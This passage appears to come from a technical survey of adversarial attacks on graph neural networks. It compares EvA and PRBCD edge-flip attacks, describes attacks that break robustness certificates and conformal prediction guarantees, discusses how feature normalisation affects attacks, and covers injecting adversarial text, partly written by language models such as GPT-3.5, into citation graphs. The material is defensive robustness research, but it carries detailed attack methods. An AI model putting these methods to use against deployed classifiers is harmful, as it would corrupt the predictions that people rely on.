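EvA runs for 500 generations, or 512,000 evaluations of the model. PRBCD, the relaxed attack that optimises over random blocks of node pairs, takes 600 gradient steps. These counts exaggerate the difference in computation, because each PRBCD step processes 500,000 candidate edges, while EvA evaluates sparse graphs and can evaluate a whole population together as one large graph with 1,024 separate parts. On PubMed, the two attacks did similar damage when each had less than a minute on the same graphics card. With more time, EvA kept improving, but PRBCD hardly improved.

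### How much more damage it does

The table gives a GCN's accuracy on the attacked nodes, averaged over five splits. All of these nodes are outside the part of the graph used for training. On Cora-ML, accuracy was 81.1% before the attack.

| Budget | Cora-ML: EvA | Cora-ML: PRBCD | CiteSeer: EvA | CiteSeer: PRBCD | PubMed: EvA | PubMed: PRBCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 74.8 | 76.4 | 86.7 | 87.4 | 72.6 | 75.0 |
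| 5% | 53.0 | 66.5 | 72.7 | 81.0 | 56.2 | 64.2 |
| 10% | 42.0 | 58.5 | 58.3 | 74.3 | 42.9 | 55.5 |
| 20% | 35.4 | 47.2 | 44.3 | 67.6 | 39.1 | 43.9 |

With a 10% budget on Cora-ML, EvA's roughly 150 flips reduced the number of correct predictions by about 110, while PRBCD's reduced it by about 63. Both attacks had the same budget, so PRBCD was at least 16.5 points short of the best possible attack. The shortfall may be larger, since nobody knows how far EvA is from the optimum.

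The gap between EvA and PRBCD varies a lot with the model and the data. On a graph attention network (GAT), which learns how much weight to give each neighbour, EvA reduced accuracy on Cora-ML to 15.3% at a 10% budget, while PRBCD reduced it to 49.6%. On two graphs of Amazon products that customers often buy together, the differences at the same budget were only 4.6 and 1.9 percentage points.

EvA's lead also depends on how the model was trained. When the GCN was trained on the whole clean graph, EvA led on Cora-ML by 5.0 points at a 10% budget, but PRBCD led at 20%, with 56.1% against EvA's 57.4%. The difference at 20% is smaller than the standard deviations, but in the main experiment EvA led by 12 points at that budget.

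A defender who tests only with PRBCD can greatly overestimate a model's robustness. Akhondzadeh and colleagues trained a GCN against PRBCD and then attacked it with a 10% budget. Its accuracy was 64.1% under PRBCD, up from 58.5% without that training, but only 49.1% under EvA. Training against EvA also helped only modestly, raising accuracy under EvA from 37.7% to 44.9% at a 15% budget.

### Is the loss responsible?

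EvA differs from PRBCD in at least three ways. It uses no gradients, it optimises accuracy instead of a substitute loss, and it explores with a large population instead of improving one solution. Any of these could explain the gap.

Akhondzadeh and colleagues rebuilt the 2018 attack in their own faster framework and changed one part at a time. The accuracies are for a GCN on Cora-ML with a 10% budget.

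| Attack | What it optimises | Mutation | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older genetic attack | cross-entropy | untargeted | 76.9 |
| With the new mutation | cross-entropy | targeted and adaptive | 68.8 |
| With the new fitness | accuracy | untargeted | 48.3 |
| EvA | accuracy | targeted and adaptive | 42.0 |
| PRBCD | tanh-margin | none, uses gradients | 58.5 |

(Elsewhere the same paper gives 68.8% as the result of the older attack itself. That is the figure for the version with the new mutation, so the comparison there understates how far EvA has moved from its predecessor.)

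The first two rows are some evidence against the view that gradients are the main problem, because both attacks search over whole flips without any gradient and still do much worse than PRBCD. Depending on which change is made first, replacing cross-entropy with accuracy removes 27 to 29 points, and using the better mutation removes 6 to 8.

Cross-entropy is a poor objective for a genetic search, as it is for PGD, because it rewards further damage to nodes that the model already misclassifies. PRBCD uses the tanh-margin loss instead, which gives little weight to nodes far from the decision boundary. Comparing PRBCD with a genetic search that uses the same loss would therefore separate the effect of EvA's search from that of its objective. Akhondzadeh and colleagues ran that search and describe accuracy as only slightly better than tanh-margin as a fitness function. If so, most of the 16.5-point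 gap between EvA and PRBCD would remain if both used tanh-margin.

Attacks on single nodes also support searching over whole edge flips. Accuracy doesn't work as a fitness function here, because every list of flips that fails to change the one prediction gets the same score, which makes the search random. EvA therefore uses the tanh-margin loss, as PRBCD does. Each attack's budget rose from one flip up to ten, one at a time, until the prediction changed. PRBCD did better with one flip, but EvA did better with two or more. On Cora-ML, PRBCD still failed on 16 nodes after ten flips, while EvA failed on two nodes.

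EvA is weak with one flip, even though an attacker could try all 2,809 edges at the target. A likely reason is that crossover can't make anything new from lists of length one, and a 1% mutation rate adds only about ten new candidates per generation. With the standard settings, the search would miss roughly one in ten of the possible edges.

Akhondzadeh and colleagues explain the reversal by saying that a greedy attack can find the optimum for budgets of up to two flips. This is true for one flip but not always for two, as the earlier example with flips A, B and C showed.

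### Separating the gradient from the search

The loss is mostly ruled out, so the remaining possible causes are the gradient's error in estimating the effect of a whole edge flip and the way PRBCD explores. These two are harder to separate.

The argument against the gradient relies partly on pairs of edge flips whose joint effect reverses their separate effects. Akhondzadeh and colleagues call such pairs "not rare" because they found several around every node. But they do not give the frequency. Each node has 2,809 possible edges, which make 3.9 million pairs, so several per node could still be a tiny share.

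A genetic algorithm is not guaranteed to find such combinations either. It scores whole lists of flips, so it can reward two flips that work well together, but only once both are in the same list. For a single target with ten flips, the chance that at least one of 1,024 random lists contains a particular pair of edges is about 1%. The search therefore benefits from interactions only if many different combinations would work.

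Akhondzadeh and colleagues gave PRBCD more computation on PubMed, running it for up to 1,000 steps or raising its block size to four million pairs, but its results barely changed. EvA improved with larger populations, up to 4,096 lists, and to a lesser extent with more generations. The researchers infer that PRBCD gets stuck in local optima.

That fits the evidence, but so do two other explanations. The best fractional solution may have no good counterpart among discrete graphs, in which case more steps won't help either. The block experiment is also weaker than it sounds, because a block of four million covers only 2% of PubMed's roughly 194 million pairs of nodes. PRBCD draws its blocks from all pairs, while EvA considers only those that include an attacked node, so part of EvA's lead may come from restricting its search to those pairs.

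In the ablation, the version with accuracy as fitness and untargeted mutation did not have this advantage and still beat PRBCD by 10.2 points. Targeting added the remaining 6.3 points, which is roughly the most the advantage could have contributed.

With a 10% budget, both attacks use most of their flips on nodes with few edges, but EvA uses more than PRBCD does on well-connected nodes and on nodes that the model classifies by a large margin. The tanh-margin loss is almost flat for such nodes, so their gradient is close to zero and PRBCD is unlikely to start with them, even if a few flips would be enough to change their classification. A search that compares complete lists of flips is less affected because it measures the loss after all the flips, not its slope at the start. It is somewhat artificial to blame either the loss or the gradient alone, since the same loss can work well when a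 search uses it and poorly when a gradient attack does.

Two experiments would help settle the matter. One would run PRBCD from many random starts, restricted to node pairs that include an attacked node, and keep the best result. The other would start EvA from PRBCD's solution to see whether it is easy to improve. Akhondzadeh and colleagues mention combining gradients with evolutionary search as a possible next step.

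### Splitting the targets on large graphs

EvA's advantage over PRBCD nearly disappears on ogbn-arxiv, a citation network with about 170,000 papers, unless the attacker changes the procedure. The GCN's accuracy is 70.5% before the attack. With a 0.1% budget, EvA lowers it to 69.2% and PRBCD to 69.8%. With a 0.5% budget, EvA lowers it to 67.6% and PRBCD to 68.6%. At 1%, PRBCD is slightly ahead, lowering accuracy to 66.3% compared with 66.9% for EvA.

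The random search works poorly in a space of 14 billion pairs. Raising the budget from 1% to 10% gives EvA ten times as many flips but lowers accuracy by only another 3.4 points.

The remedy is to split the attacked nodes into groups and give each group a share of the budget in proportion to the number of edges that touch it. The attacker finds flips for the first group, makes them, and then attacks the second group on the altered graph. After the last group, the attacker measures the accuracy on all the nodes again, since later flips may have undone some earlier damage.

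This shrinks the search. Choosing ten flips in order from 1,000 candidates gives 10^30 possible lists, while choosing five for one group and then five for another gives 2 × 10^15. But the attacker can no longer trade flips between groups or plan for both at once.

For ogbn-arxiv, Akhondzadeh and colleagues used 98 groups of about 500 nodes, with 45 lists and 300 generations for each.

| Budget | EvA on all targets together (%) | EvA with splitting (%) |
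|---|---|---|
| 1% | 66.9 | 61.1 |
| 2% | 66.8 | 56.3 |
| 5% | 65.2 | 51.6 |
| 10% | 63.5 | 47.6 |

On Cora-ML, splitting made no real difference.

Splitting also improves PRBCD. Split PRBCD still does less damage than EvA, but on ogbn-arxiv it did clearly more than ordinary PRBCD with a block of ten million pairs, the largest that fitted on the graphics card. Akhondzadeh and colleagues give this improvement more prominence in the version published in 2026 at the machine-learning conference ICLR, whose abstract presents splitting as an improvement to both EvA and existing gradient-based attacks.

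Split PRBCD finds much better flips than PRBCD while using the same relaxation, loss and kind of gradient. So on this graph at least, a good part of PRBCD's shortfall came from how it organised the search rather than from its gradients. Some of the gain may also come from extra computation, because Split PRBCD runs a separate attack for each of the 98 groups.

In another test on the same network, the attacker controlled 1,000 random nodes, as if they were purchased accounts, and tried to make the model misclassify 1,500 others. With a 1% budget, EvA lowered accuracy to 59.3%, and PRBCD lowered it to 64.9%. With a 5% budget, the difference was less than one percentage point.

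### When each node has its own limit

A limit on the total number of flips still lets an attacker attach many new edges to one node, which would be easy to spot. LRBCD, a variant of PRBCD, also forbids increasing any node's degree by more than half. It accepts proposed flips in order of their weights from the gradient search, skipping any that break this rule.

EvA has no such weights, so its local version ranks each flip by how many lists in the population contain it, assuming that useful flips spread. In the first generations, when these counts mean little, it removes offending flips at random.

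| GCN accuracy (%) | Cora-ML, 10% | Cora-ML, 20% | PubMed, 10% | PubMed, 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local EvA | 56.1 | 52.9 | 61.5 | 60.5 |
| LRBCD | 64.4 | 57.4 | 60.2 | 54.1 |

On PubMed, the gradient-based LRBCD beats EvA from a 10% budget upwards, and by more than six points at 20%, although Akhondzadeh and colleagues describe EvA as consistently better. Local EvA barely improves on this dataset as the budget doubles. They note that many flips in a typical PubMed list break the degree rule, so random repairs replace much of each list with noise. This makes it harder for the search to build on small random improvements, because each one sets off another round of repairs.

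### Objectives that have no gradient

EvA needs only the model's predictions and a way to score them, so an attacker can change the objective without designing a new smooth loss. Akhondzadeh and colleagues use this to attack two kinds of safeguard.

One is a robustness certificate based on randomised smoothing. The defender runs the model on many randomly altered copies of the graph and takes a majority vote for each node. If the vote is lopsided enough, a theorem guarantees that no change up to a given size can overturn it. EvA searches for flips that minimise the number of nodes with this guarantee. Running the model on fresh random copies for every candidate would take too long, so the attacker reuses one set of copies and redraws only the entries that a candidate flips. The final evaluation does not use this shortcut.

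On Cora-ML, the share of certified nodes fell while the accuracy of the majority vote stayed the same, so a defender who checked accuracy on some labelled nodes would notice nothing. With a 5% budget, the share of nodes that were both certified and correct fell below the accuracy of a model that ignores edges.

The other safeguard is conformal prediction, in which the model returns a set of labels that should contain the true one at a chosen rate, such as 90%. The defender sets the cut-off for including a label at a quantile of the scores on labelled calibration nodes. Flipping edges can shift the scores of the calibration nodes and the attacked nodes by different amounts, and the guarantee then fails. EvA pushed the actual rate below the chosen one quickly on an ordinary GCN and more slowly on an adversarially trained one. A second version of the attack enlarged the sets, making them less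 informative.

Akhondzadeh and colleagues did not compare EvA with a gradient-based attack on either safeguard, so these experiments show that EvA is flexible but not whether it is stronger. Other researchers have chosen evolutionary search for the same flexibility. In *GraphTextack*, Ma, Trivedi and Koutra (2026) add new nodes to graphs whose models also process text, and evolve the nodes' connections and features together without access to the model's internals. They report that the attack outperformed 12 baselines on five datasets. In *SOPA*, You, Zhou and colleagues (2026) apply evolutionary search to poisoning, where the search must account for the model retraining on the altered graph.

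EvA needs no gradients, but it is still impractical against a live service. With the standard settings, an attacker who sees only predictions would have to submit about half a million altered graphs, and would need the true labels of the attacked nodes to compute the accuracy. Akhondzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that so many queries can be unrealistic and leave a version that needs fewer to future work. A defender who owns the model has neither problem and can run the search for as long as it keeps finding better attacks.

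## Whether node features are continuous, and what normalisation changes

So far, we have assumed that features are real numbers when comparing them with edges. In the citation networks that researchers use most, a raw feature often records only whether a word occurs in a document, so it is as discrete as an edge. Software often rescales these zeros and ones before passing them to the model. The resulting fractions look continuous, but an attacker can still only add or remove whole words.

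### What the loaders supply

The form of a dataset's node features depends on how the dataset is loaded and preprocessed. A loader on Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets, reads Cora as 1,433 true-or-false columns, one for each word. In version 1.7.1 of PyTorch Geometric (PyG), a GNN library, the loader for .npz files sets every positive feature to 1, so even word counts become binary. PyG's optional NormalizeFeatures transform makes each row sum to one.

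The Deep Graph Library (DGL) row-normalises Cora by default. The loading class in DGL's guide runs the features of Cora, CiteSeer and PubMed through the same preprocessing function. For another group of benchmark graphs, DGL returns the attribute matrix as floating-point numbers, so a file of word counts could give binary features in PyG and counts in DGL.

Two other forms of node features are real-valued from the start. Standardised features have the mean subtracted and are divided by the standard deviation. *Graph Robustness Benchmark* (Zheng, Zou and colleagues, 2021) uses a version of these. Text embeddings are dense vectors that a language model computes from a whole document, and a single entry has no meaning of its own.

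### Adding one word to a row of four

If a paper contains four words from the vocabulary, its binary row has four ones, which row normalisation turns into four entries of 0.25. Adding a fifth word from the vocabulary gives five entries of 0.2. This one legal edit changes every non-zero entry, raising the new word's entry by 0.2 and lowering each of the other four by 0.05.

An attacker who edits the normalised row directly might write a 1 for the new word, giving (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 1). The new word then has four times the weight of each of the others, which no document can produce if every word counts once. Normalising the row again gives (0.125, 0.125, 0.125, 0.125, 0.5), where the ratio is still four to one.

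A limit of ε = 0.1 rules out flipping any binary entry, because a flip changes the entry by 1. In the normalised row, the same limit lets the attacker change each 0.25 by up to 40% and give a weight of up to 0.1 to each of the 1,429 words in Cora's vocabulary that the paper doesn't contain. These added weights could total 142.9, while the original row's weights total 1.

Yet under this generous limit, the author could not add even one word to the paper, because the new entry would be 0.2. If the paper had ten words, the author could add any number of words, because no new entry could exceed 1/11 and no old entry could fall by more than the 0.1 it started with. On row-normalised features, ε is therefore a poor measure of how much of a document has changed.

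Euclidean budgets have a similar problem. If each of Cora's 2,708 papers had 20 words, the binary feature matrix would have a Euclidean norm of 233 and the normalised matrix a norm of 11.6. A budget of 10 would be 4% of the binary norm but 86% of the normalised one. A difference like this could explain why the closed-form attack by Mafi and colleagues did far more damage on Cora in one experiment than in another with the same budget.

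In PyG 2.7.0, NormalizeFeatures first subtracts the smallest value in the whole matrix, then divides each row by its sum, or by 1 if the sum is smaller than that. The subtraction has no effect on a matrix of zeros and ones. But if an attacker takes small gradient steps on the raw matrix and lets one absent word fall to −0.1 before running the transform, the subtraction raises every entry by 0.1. In the row of an untouched four-word paper, the four real words then have 3% of the weight and the absent words have 97%. A PGD attack on raw features therefore has to clip at zero, because a single negative entry can shift weight to absent words in every node's row.

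### Normalising before the attack or inside the model

If the loader normalises the features once and the attacker starts from the result, the attacker computes the gradient as if the entries in a row were independent. If the model does the normalisation itself, the attacker can change the raw row and differentiate through the division. The attacker can end up choosing different words to add depending on which gradient it uses.

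Let g_i be the gradient of the loss with respect to the normalised entry for word i, k the number of words in the document and ḡ the average of g over those words. For a binary row, the gradient with respect to the raw entry is

∂L/∂x_i = (g_i − ḡ) / k.

A new word helps the attacker if its gradient is higher than the average for the words already in the document, because normalisation shifts weight from those words to the new one. Suppose the document's four words have gradients of −0.4, −0.2, 0 and 0.2, which average −0.1, and a candidate word has a gradient of −0.05. An attacker who works on the normalised row rejects the candidate because its gradient is negative. But adding it would move the average from −0.1 to −0.09 and, if the loss is linear in the normalised row, raise the loss by 0.01. The gradient through the normalisation correctly predicts a rise, which it estimates at 0.0125.

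The gradient overstates additions and understates deletions by the same factors as in a GNN that averages over neighbours, with k replacing the number of values averaged. Row normalisation therefore gives features a mild version of the curvature that makes edge gradients inaccurate. For a document with k = 20 words, the error is 5%.

Zheng and colleagues add layer normalisation to the model as a defence. For each node, it subtracts the mean of the node's features and divides by their standard deviation. They apply it to the input features and after every graph layer except the last. The attacker then gains nothing by adding the same amount to all of a node's features.

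They report that layer normalisation generally makes models more robust. On grb-aminer, an academic network with about 660,000 nodes, the benchmark's strongest attack left a graph attention network with 56.6% accuracy without layer normalisation and 59.7% with it. The standard deviation without it was 6.8 points, so this gain could be noise. The attackers in this benchmark also don't know the target model, so they can't differentiate through its defence.

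### Binary features are discrete and still easy to attack

In a GCN without the ReLU or row normalisation, the gradient is exact for feature changes of any size, including flipping a bag-of-words entry between 0 and 1. Discreteness alone therefore doesn't explain why gradients fail on edges.

In *Neighboring Backdoor Attacks on Graph Convolutional Network* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2022), the attacker adds one new node, the trigger, and wants the model to assign a chosen label to any node that connects to it. The trigger's features all start at zero, and the attacker may set q of them to 1. Choosing the best q features is an integer programming problem, and such problems can be very hard to solve.

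Removing the ReLU makes the best row easy to find. Each word then has a fixed score for how much it favours the chosen label over the others, and the best row contains the q words with the highest scores. This row depends only on the model's weights, so the same trigger works for every target node. Chen and colleagues also adapted existing gradient attacks to the task. On two social networks and two citation networks, all their attacks succeeded almost 100% of the time.

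This shortcut doesn't work for edges, so features and edges still differ when the features are binary. But the difference depends more on the scores being nearly linear in X than on X being continuous.

Row normalisation would change the best trigger. Suppose three words favour the chosen label by 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3. Using all three gives a total of 1.2 in a binary row but an average of 0.4 in a normalised row, so with normalisation the attacker does better using only the best word, which gives 0.5.

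### Which attacks run on which features

Li, Xie and colleagues (2020) attack only edges in *Adversarial Attack on Large Scale Graph*, which introduced SGA. They note that a whole-number budget is hard to apply to continuous features, although their gradient method would extend to both continuous and discrete features.

| Features | Flip-based attacks | PGD with a limit ε | Whole-number budget |
|---|---|---|---|
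| Binary words | run as intended | runs, but the result needs rounding | counts changed words |
| Row-normalised words | need the raw zeros and ones | runs, but the meaning of ε depends on document length | has to count words before normalisation |
| Standardised values | do not apply | runs, with ε in a common unit | does not fit |
| Text embeddings | do not apply | runs, if it also keeps the vector's length fixed | can only count words in the text |

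Attack software builds in these restrictions. GreatX, a library of graph attacks, includes a gradient attack that makes one change at a time. To change features, it multiplies each gradient by 1 − 2x, where x is the feature's current value, and replaces the chosen x with 1 − x. Both steps assume that x is 0 or 1, so the attack first checks the feature matrix and raises an error if it isn't binary. GreatX's version of Nettack makes the same check. An earlier version of GreatX checked only ten rows to save time, which is enough to catch most row-normalised matrices.

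Without the check, the code could remove a word that the attacker wanted to strengthen. Suppose a word has a normalised weight of 0.25 and raising it would increase the loss. The search would change the weight to 0.75 but record the change as a deletion, as it does for any non-zero entry. When GreatX builds the final graph, it writes 0 for each deleted feature and 1 for each added one, so this word's weight would become 0.

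The PGD class in GreatX implements Xu and colleagues' attack on edges. It accepts an argument for attacking features, but the documentation marks this as not applicable, and GreatX raises an error if a user requests a feature attack from a method that doesn't support it. GreatX therefore uses the continuous method on discrete edges and attacks features with whole flips.

DeepRobust, another library, can row-normalise features, but its preprocessing routine leaves this off by default. In the GitHub thread *Features Attack*, a user asked whether DeepRobust's attacks on whole graphs included feature attacks. The reply was that PGD could generate features, "But currently we do not support this function", and it pointed to another project's code.

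### One scale for five datasets

The Graph Robustness Benchmark treats features as real numbers throughout. Zheng and colleagues transform them with

F′ = (2/π) arctan( (F − mean(F)) / std(F) ),

where the mean and the standard deviation cover the whole matrix. The arctangent keeps every value between −1 and 1.

| Dataset | Features per node | Original range | Range after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
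| grb-cora | 302 | −2.30 to 2.40 | −0.94 to 0.94 |
| grb-citeseer | 768 | −4.55 to 1.67 | −0.96 to 0.89 |
| grb-flickr | 500 | −0.90 to 269.96 | −0.47 to 1.00 |
| grb-reddit | 602 | −28.19 to 120.96 | −0.98 to 0.99 |
| grb-aminer | 100 | −1.74 to 1.62 | −0.93 to 0.93 |

The benchmark's version of Cora has 302 real-valued features per paper, while the original has 1,433 word features, so results from attacking one version provide little evidence about the other.

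A common range makes it easy to state a limit, but equal steps in the scaled values are unequal steps in the data. At the mean, a change of 0.1 in the scaled value corresponds to 0.16 standard deviations. An entry ten standard deviations above the mean has a scaled value of 0.94, and lowering this by 0.1 moves the entry to 3.8 standard deviations above the mean. That is a change of 6.2 standard deviations, nearly 40 times the change at the mean.

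The limits apply only to new nodes. In the benchmark's modification scenario, attackers change edges but not features. In its injection scenario, they add nodes whose features can take any values between a fixed minimum and maximum. The combination of values doesn't have to resemble a real paper or user.

This freedom didn't make gradients very effective. On the grb-aminer leaderboard, the ten most robust models averaged 66.7% accuracy without an attack. Injecting nodes with PGD features lowered the average to 65.9%, about the same as random injection (65.8%). The best attack, TDGIA, lowered it to 60.8%. The attackers had to optimise against a surrogate, so PGD's poor result may reflect weak transfer to strong models.

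Users of GRB need to check how their features are scaled. GRB's loader applies the arctangent by default to the benchmark's own datasets, although the documentation lists the default as no scaling. The documentation also lists a sigmoid option, but the scaling function doesn't implement it and returns the original values without a warning.

### How feature scale changes edge gradients

Normalisation also affects attacks that change only edges, because an edge passes each endpoint's features to the other. Suppose an attacker can connect the target to one of two documents, one with 40 words and the other with ten, and every word in both favours the rival class by 0.05. With binary features, the longer document adds 2.0 to the rival's lead and the shorter one adds 0.5, before degree normalisation, so the gradient favours an edge to the longer document. After row normalisation, both add 0.05,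 and the gradient no longer favours either.

Multiplying the whole feature matrix by a constant also changes the gradients. In a GCN with fixed weights and no bias terms, it multiplies every score by the same constant and leaves the predicted classes unchanged. But it changes a factor in the cross-entropy gradient that shrinks as the model becomes more confident. With two classes, making the features ten times larger raises a margin of 1 to 10 and cuts this factor from 0.27 to 0.00005. The scores also become ten times as sensitive to each edge, which partly offsets this, and the edge gradients shrink by a factor of about 600 overall.

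For one target and two classes, the edge ranking stays the same until the gradients round to zero. In an attack on many nodes, the ranking can change because edges that affect confidently classified nodes lose most of their gradient. Li and colleagues noticed vanishing gradients in their edge attack and added a scale factor to counter them. GreatX divides the scores by an adjustable constant for the same purpose. At a margin of 10, dividing by 5 would make the edge gradients about 500 times larger.

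A model trained on rescaled features can compensate by learning larger or smaller weights, but it probably won't compensate fully, because training usually penalises large weights.

### Turning an attacked vector back into text

An attacker on a citation network can upload a paper but can't set its row of the feature matrix X directly, because the defender computes that row from the text by any method they like. In *Intruding with Words*, Lei, Hu and colleagues (2024) therefore asked how much of a feature attack's effect remains when the attacker has to supply text.

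One study tested attacks that inject new papers into the citation graphs Cora, CiteSeer and PubMed. The target was a three-layer GCN trained on the clean graph. In one design, the node features were embeddings from GTR, a language model whose vectors all have length 1. The attacker optimised the new nodes' vectors with PGD and projected each one back onto the unit sphere after every step. The attacker then used a second model to try to reconstruct a text from each vector, with 20 rounds of correction.

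The table gives the GCN's accuracy. For the attack on the vectors themselves, it shows the strongest of five injection methods, and for the recovered text it shows MetaGIA, one of the five. In the last row, the attacker also optimised the vectors to resemble those of ordinary papers.

| Accuracy (%) | Cora | CiteSeer | PubMed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 87.2 | 75.9 | 87.9 |
| Attacked vectors | 31.1 | 21.5 | 38.3 |
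| Text recovered from the vectors | 71.4 | 69.4 | 59.0 |
| Recovered text, with the similarity reward | 65.8 | 65.1 | 58.6 |

On Cora, the vectors lowered accuracy by 56 points, but the text recovered from them lowered it by only 16. The reconstruction had mostly failed, as Lei and colleagues found when they embedded the recovered texts and measured an average cosine similarity of only 0.14 to the intended vectors. Every intended vector had the right length, but embeddings of real documents occupy a much smaller part of the sphere.

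The similarity reward raised similarity to 0.67 on Cora and strengthened the text attack, although it weakened the attack on the vectors. The texts were still incoherent. On PubMed, similarity rose from 0.06 to 0.59, but accuracy barely changed. Much of the damage there probably came from connecting papers to strange text of any kind, since the texts produced without the reward were almost unrelated to the vectors that PGD had chosen.

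Lei and colleagues prompted GPT-3.5 to write harmful texts directly, asking for texts that differed from their neighbours, covered unrelated subjects or mixed several classes. The resulting papers were readable, but the attack was weak, and accuracy on Cora never fell below 80%.

Their most successful design went back to binary features. Each new paper starts with a row of zeros, one for each word in a 500-word vocabulary. The attacker repeatedly flips the entries with the largest gradients until the row reaches its word limit. A language model then writes a text that contains the selected words. If the model is open, the attacker can also block it from using words that should be absent.

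This works because a text is easy to check against a binary row. The texts did about as much damage as the rows themselves, and with two of the injection methods they lowered accuracy on Cora from 86.5% to about 48%. The discrete features were the more practical target for a gradient attack.

Longer word lists make the binary attack stronger, but not necessarily the text attack, because the language model leaves out more of the required words as the list grows. On Cora and CiteSeer, the text attack worked best with about 10% of the vocabulary, or 50 words.

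The attacker also has to guess how the defender will process the text. When the defender switched from bag-of-words to GTR, texts written for bag-of-words left accuracy on Cora at about 78%. One set of texts recovered from GTR vectors left accuracy at 66.7% against a GTR model but 84.9% against bag-of-words. The injected rows were nearly empty in the second case because bag-of-words discards words outside its vocabulary.

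A defender can even ignore the graph. On PubMed, a language model was 89.8% accurate when it read only the target paper's text, which injected neighbours could not have affected. On Cora, ignoring the neighbours gave lower accuracy (67.9%) than using them, both on the clean graph (78.6%) and under attack (74.8%).

### Later attacks on text

Several later studies make the text itself the input. *S-GAP* (2026) defines an attack on an existing node as modified text plus added and removed edges. In *Can LLMs Fool Graph Learning?* (2026), a language model rewrites a paper's title, keeping some of the original words but adding a keyword from another class. The budget limits the number of changes to the text, much as an edge budget limits the number of flips, and the attack uses no gradients. *Navigating the Black Box* (2025) also uses language models to write text for injected nodes.

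Gradients can still help with attacks on words. *Unveiling the Vulnerability of Graph-LLMs* (2025) describes TextHoaxer, which turns the choice of substitute words into a continuous optimisation over embeddings, much as Xu and colleagues do with edges. The study also compares attacks on text with attacks on the derived vectors, including FGSM, at matched limits on cosine similarity. This is fairer than limiting one attack by number of words and the other by ε, but a vector within the limit may still not correspond to any text.

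Researchers face the same difficulty outside graphs. Some combinations of values in a database row can be impossible even when the columns are real-valued, so *CaFA* (2025) runs a version of PGD on the rows and then projects the results onto constraints it mines from the data. *Evaluating the Robustness of Adversarial Defenses in Malware Detection Systems* (2025) proposes a way to round continuous changes back to the binary features that malware detectors use.

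How far a text edit moves the features depends on the encoder. Ma and colleagues compared encoders on PubMed and found that the three most robust, all based on language models, separated the classes into more distinct clusters. Simpler embeddings separated them poorly, so a small shift in features could move a paper across a class boundary.

Language models can also add a weakness if they take the attacked text directly as input. In *ZeroGAR* (2026), text edits lowered accuracy by a relative 8% when a GNN made the prediction, but by 20% to 21% when a language model did, in two families of models. In one of these families, the language model typically receives the altered text twice, once as words and once through the graph representation computed from them. In *TrustGLM* (2025), TextHoaxer succeeded on 24% of Cora targets and 15% of targets in a product network against GraphTranslator, a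 language-model system that makes more use of the graph.

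## Whether feature changes or edge changes do more damage

An edge attack can do more damage than a feature attack even if its search is worse at finding the most harmful changes. Experiments usually report the damage each attack did but not the maximum damage possible with that type of change, so a difference between two attacks can come from the search method or from the type of change.

### Budgets without a common unit

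No value of ε is equivalent to one edge flip, because ε limits how far each feature may change but not how many features change. In the graph of three papers, inserting the edge a–c lowers the margin of a by 0.59, and changing the features of a and b by up to ε lowers it by 3.03ε. The edge does nearly twice as much damage if ε is 0.1, but the features do more if ε is 0.3. The two do equal damage when ε is about 0.195, but this value would change with different weights.

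The comparison also depends on the number of features. As in the earlier example with 1,000 features, the damage from a fixed ε grows with the length of the feature vector, so the same ε is a larger budget on CiteSeer, which has 3,703 features, than on PubMed, which has 500.

Binary features make the arithmetic easier, because a word flip and an edge flip both change an entry by 1. But the two flips can still differ in how hard they are to make and to detect.

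### One word against one edge

Zügner and colleagues compared word flips and edge flips on a citation network with binary features. They ran three versions of Nettack, which could flip only words, only edges, or either, and measured the rival class's average lead over the correct class on the surrogate model as the number of flips grew. Edge flips raised this lead more than word flips did. The version that could flip either raised it most and needed only about three flips to cause a misclassification.

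Edge changes did more damage here even though the search for them was less reliable, so a better search can't explain their advantage. On the surrogate, the effects of word flips add up, so for a given rival class, picking the best word at each step gives the best possible set of words. Picking the best edge at each step can miss a better set of edges.

The likely reason is that a new edge brings in all of another paper's words at once. Suppose a GCN has a single layer and the target has degree 3, including its self-loop. If a typical word favours the rival class by w, adding one to the target raises the rival's lead by w/3. Connecting the target to another paper of degree 3 raises both degrees to 4, so each of that paper's words adds w/4. With 19 words, about the average on Cora, the total is 4.75w, or 14 times as much, before subtracting the drop in the old neighbours' contributions. An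 attacker would pick an unusually harmful word, which narrows the gap, but even if that word is five times as harmful as a typical one, the edge does nearly three times as much damage.

In the graph of three papers, by contrast, the feature change does more damage than the edge change, because each document contains only one word. Adding the second word to paper *a* lowers its margin by 1.25, about twice the effect of the edge change.

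Nettack's rules for keeping changes inconspicuous also restrict both edge flips and feature flips, but nobody has shown that they restrict them equally. The cut-off for changes to the degree distribution is so tight that two samples from the same power law would fail the test 95% of the time. To test added words, Zügner and colleagues use a graph that links words occurring together somewhere in the data. A random step from one of the document's words must reach the new word with at least half of the highest achievable probability. Removing words is always allowed. Without these rules, Nettack often chose words that were rare in the target's class, such as "david" for papers on neural networks. The word rule may therefore have ruled out some of the feature attack's best options.

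### One node's features against one edge

In *Single-Node Attacks for Fooling Graph Neural Networks*, Finkelshtein, Baskin and colleagues (2020) gave the attacker a single node, picked at random from those close enough to influence the victim. The model was a two-layer GCN with fixed weights. The attacker could either change that node's features, within set budgets, or flip one of its edges.

| Dataset | Features per node | Features the attacker may change | Largest change to each |
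|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 1,433 | 14 | a whole word |
| CiteSeer | 3,703 | 37 | a whole word |
| PubMed | 500 | 25 | 0.04 |
| Twitter | 10,000 | 1,000 | 0.01 |

These are the defaults in the appendix, but the main text gives 0.1 as the largest change on both PubMed and Twitter. The Twitter network consists of users, and the task is to detect hateful ones.

In a second round, the attacker could choose the node or edge by its gradient. The next table gives the GCN's accuracy in both rounds, and when the attacker changed the victim's own features.

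| Accuracy (%) | Cora | CiteSeer | PubMed | Twitter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 80.5 | 68.5 | 78.5 | 89.1 |
| Features of a random node | 71.5 | 47.7 | 74.3 | 85.5 |
| One edge of a random node | 70.5 | 48.2 | 59.7 | 82.7 |
| Features of a chosen node | 64.4 | 37.5 | 68.5 | 53.9 |
| One chosen edge | 29.7 | 11.9 | 15.3 | 82.0 |
| Features of the victim | 53.4 | 23.4 | 46.3 | 80.1 |

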